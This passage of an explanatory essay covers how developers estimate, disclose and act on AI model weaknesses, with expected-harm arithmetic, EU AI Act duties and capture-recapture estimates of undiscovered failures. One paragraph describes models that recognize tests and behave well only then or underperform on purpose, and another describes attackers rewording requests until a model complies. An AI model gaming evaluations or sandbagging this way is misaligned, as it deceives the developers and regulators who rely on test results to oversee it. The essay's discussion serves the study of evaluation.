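Questions about medicine doses account for about 90% of the expected harm, even though they make up only one request in 2,000 and produce far fewer failures than the other two areas. This is because parents often can't tell that a dose is wrong, and a mistake can be very harmful. A developer who ranked the areas by number of failures would put doses last.

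Suppose the developer won't release a model if any area has an expected harm above $50,000 per million requests. Training that halves the failure rate on dose questions would reduce the harm to $75,000. A warning that cuts the share of missed errors from 60% to 40% would reduce it to $100,000. Doing both would reduce it to $50,000, which meets the limit. If software recognized 90% of the dose questions and sent them to a pharmacist who made no mistakes, the harm would fall to $15,000, not counting the cost of the pharmacist's time for 450 questions.

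Errors in the estimates carry over to the result. If the 10% failure rate comes from 5 failures in 50 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, which puts the harm between $50,000 and $330,000. The 50 tests also have to resemble what parents ask, so the developer can't take the failure rate from an adaptive search.

The cost per error is even harder to estimate. An average of $5,000 could mean that most wrong doses do no harm and a few put a child in hospital. For harms that severe, a developer might prefer to limit the number of missed errors instead of putting a price on them.

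Delaying a release can also do harm, because people keep using the old model. If the old model gets 20% of dose questions wrong and the new one gets 10% wrong, users get twice as many wrong answers to those questions during the delay as they would with the new model. Delay makes more sense when the new version may be worse than the old one and a test could soon show whether it is. For example, a short delay to write a sycophancy test might have kept OpenAI from releasing the GPT-4o update it later withdrew.

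### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applicants' CVs and deciding who can get a loan. A model that helps someone with a recipe wouldn't normally count, even if it often adds fractions incorrectly.

One of these duties is to disclose known limits. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for the organizations that use them. The instructions must give the system's limitations, its expected accuracy, and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the measures that let people oversee the system. If the provider (broadly, the company that develops the system) has already found a weak area, it would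 often belong in these instructions.

A duty to disclose does little about weaknesses that nobody has looked for. On its own, it could even discourage searching, since a company that finds more has more to admit. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9* goes further and comes closest to a duty to search. Providers have to:

- identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights
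- estimate the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse
- test the system before release against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance
- reduce the risks until they judge what remains to be acceptable
- keep reviewing the risks throughout the system's life, using data collected after release.

In effect, a provider that can't honestly call the remaining risk acceptable has to hold the system back or keep working on it. But the article doesn't set a numerical threshold or require a particular kind of search, and it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better technical information.

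Much depends on what counts as foreseeable. A provider could argue that it had no reason to expect a strange failure in a rare kind of CV, but that argument gets weaker as searches get cheaper. If a $50 search would have found the failure, a regulator could reasonably say the provider should have foreseen it.

None of these high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026. An amendment that summer postponed them because, according to its text, technical standards and national oversight bodies weren't ready (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Under the revised *Article 113*, the duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the examples above, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

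A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Until more are published, providers have little official guidance on how much testing is enough.

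The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, has applied since August 2, 2025. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the amendment didn't suspend the chapter's obligations.

### Risks that a search reaches only in part

The methods in the earlier sections are best suited to addressing the harm that occurs when a model can't do a task and someone relies on its answer anyway. Training reduces the number of tasks the model can't do, and routing, restrictions and warnings reduce how often people rely on it for tasks it still can't do.

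Misuse differs from other failures because a model that gives working instructions for making a poison has succeeded at the task, and the user wanted the answer. A search can still help if the developer counts compliance as a failure, as Jones and colleagues did. But an attacker keeps rewording a request until the model complies, so the failure rate on a fixed set of requests can greatly underestimate how often attackers succeed.

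Models that behave differently when tested pose another problem, because every method that runs the model assumes that it behaves similarly in tests and in use. A model that recognized a test could behave well only during the test. It could also do badly on purpose, and the developer would record a weakness the model didn't have. Repeating the test in new settings wouldn't expose either problem if the model recognized those as tests too. The signs of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra's coding replays don't show that the model changed its behavior, but they make its good results harder to interpret.

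### Attackers can use the map too

A list of a model's weaknesses could help people who want to exploit them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use automated searches like theirs to find exploitable behavior or write prompts that attack a model. They recommend running the searches only when the tester is authorized, and publishing summaries of failure modes instead of the most dangerous prompts.

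How much a summary helps an attacker depends on the weakness. Telling people that a model adds fractions badly hardly helps an attacker, and it helps everyone else. But if a model that sorts job applications overrated any CV containing a certain phrase, applicants would start using the phrase once this became public, and employers could do little until the developer repaired the model. It makes sense to repair a weakness before publishing it unless users can avoid it.

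Keeping the findings secret offers limited protection, because searches like ProbeLLM's cost little to run and an attacker with access to the model could run one too. The developer's main advantage is being able to search before release, and it loses that advantage if nobody acts on the results.

### A clean search may have missed something

If a search finds no serious weaknesses, or the developer fixes all the ones it finds, people may trust the model too much. Cheng and colleagues report that repeated runs of AutoDetect had similarly high failure rates but found different problems. A single run therefore gives an incomplete list of problems, even when the failure rate looks stable across runs.

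Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many weak areas remain undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose each search finds 20 weak areas, and 5 appear on both lists. The second search found a quarter of the areas on the first list, so it probably found about a quarter of all the weak areas, which puts the total near 80. Together the searches found 35, leaving about 45 undiscovered.

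The real number is probably higher, because easy-to-find weaknesses tend to turn up in both searches and make the lists look more complete than they are. Two searches that use the same tester model will also share its blind spots. Even so, telling a buyer "we found 35 weak areas and estimate that at least 45 remain" would be much more useful than saying "we fixed everything we found".

### Updates make the map out of date

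Each new version of a model can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones. Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on several generations of models from OpenAI and Mistral. The average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5-turbo, released in March 2023, to 29% for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a specialized topic in spectroscopy. The error rate fell from 81% for Mistral's oldest model to 57% for its newest, but both had 16 groups. Each search generated its own questions, so these comparisons are rough.

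If the map still includes a warning about fractions after the developer has fixed that problem, people will reject correct answers. An outdated map also omits new weaknesses. The fix itself can make the map outdated, because training on one weak area also affects how the model performs on other tasks.

A developer can keep the questions from earlier searches and run them on every new version. This takes little work and shows whether old weaknesses have gone or come back, as long as the developer keeps the questions out of training. But it can't reveal a new kind of failure, so each major update also needs a new search. Companies that use a model through the internet need to know when it changes, or they could rely on test results from an older version.
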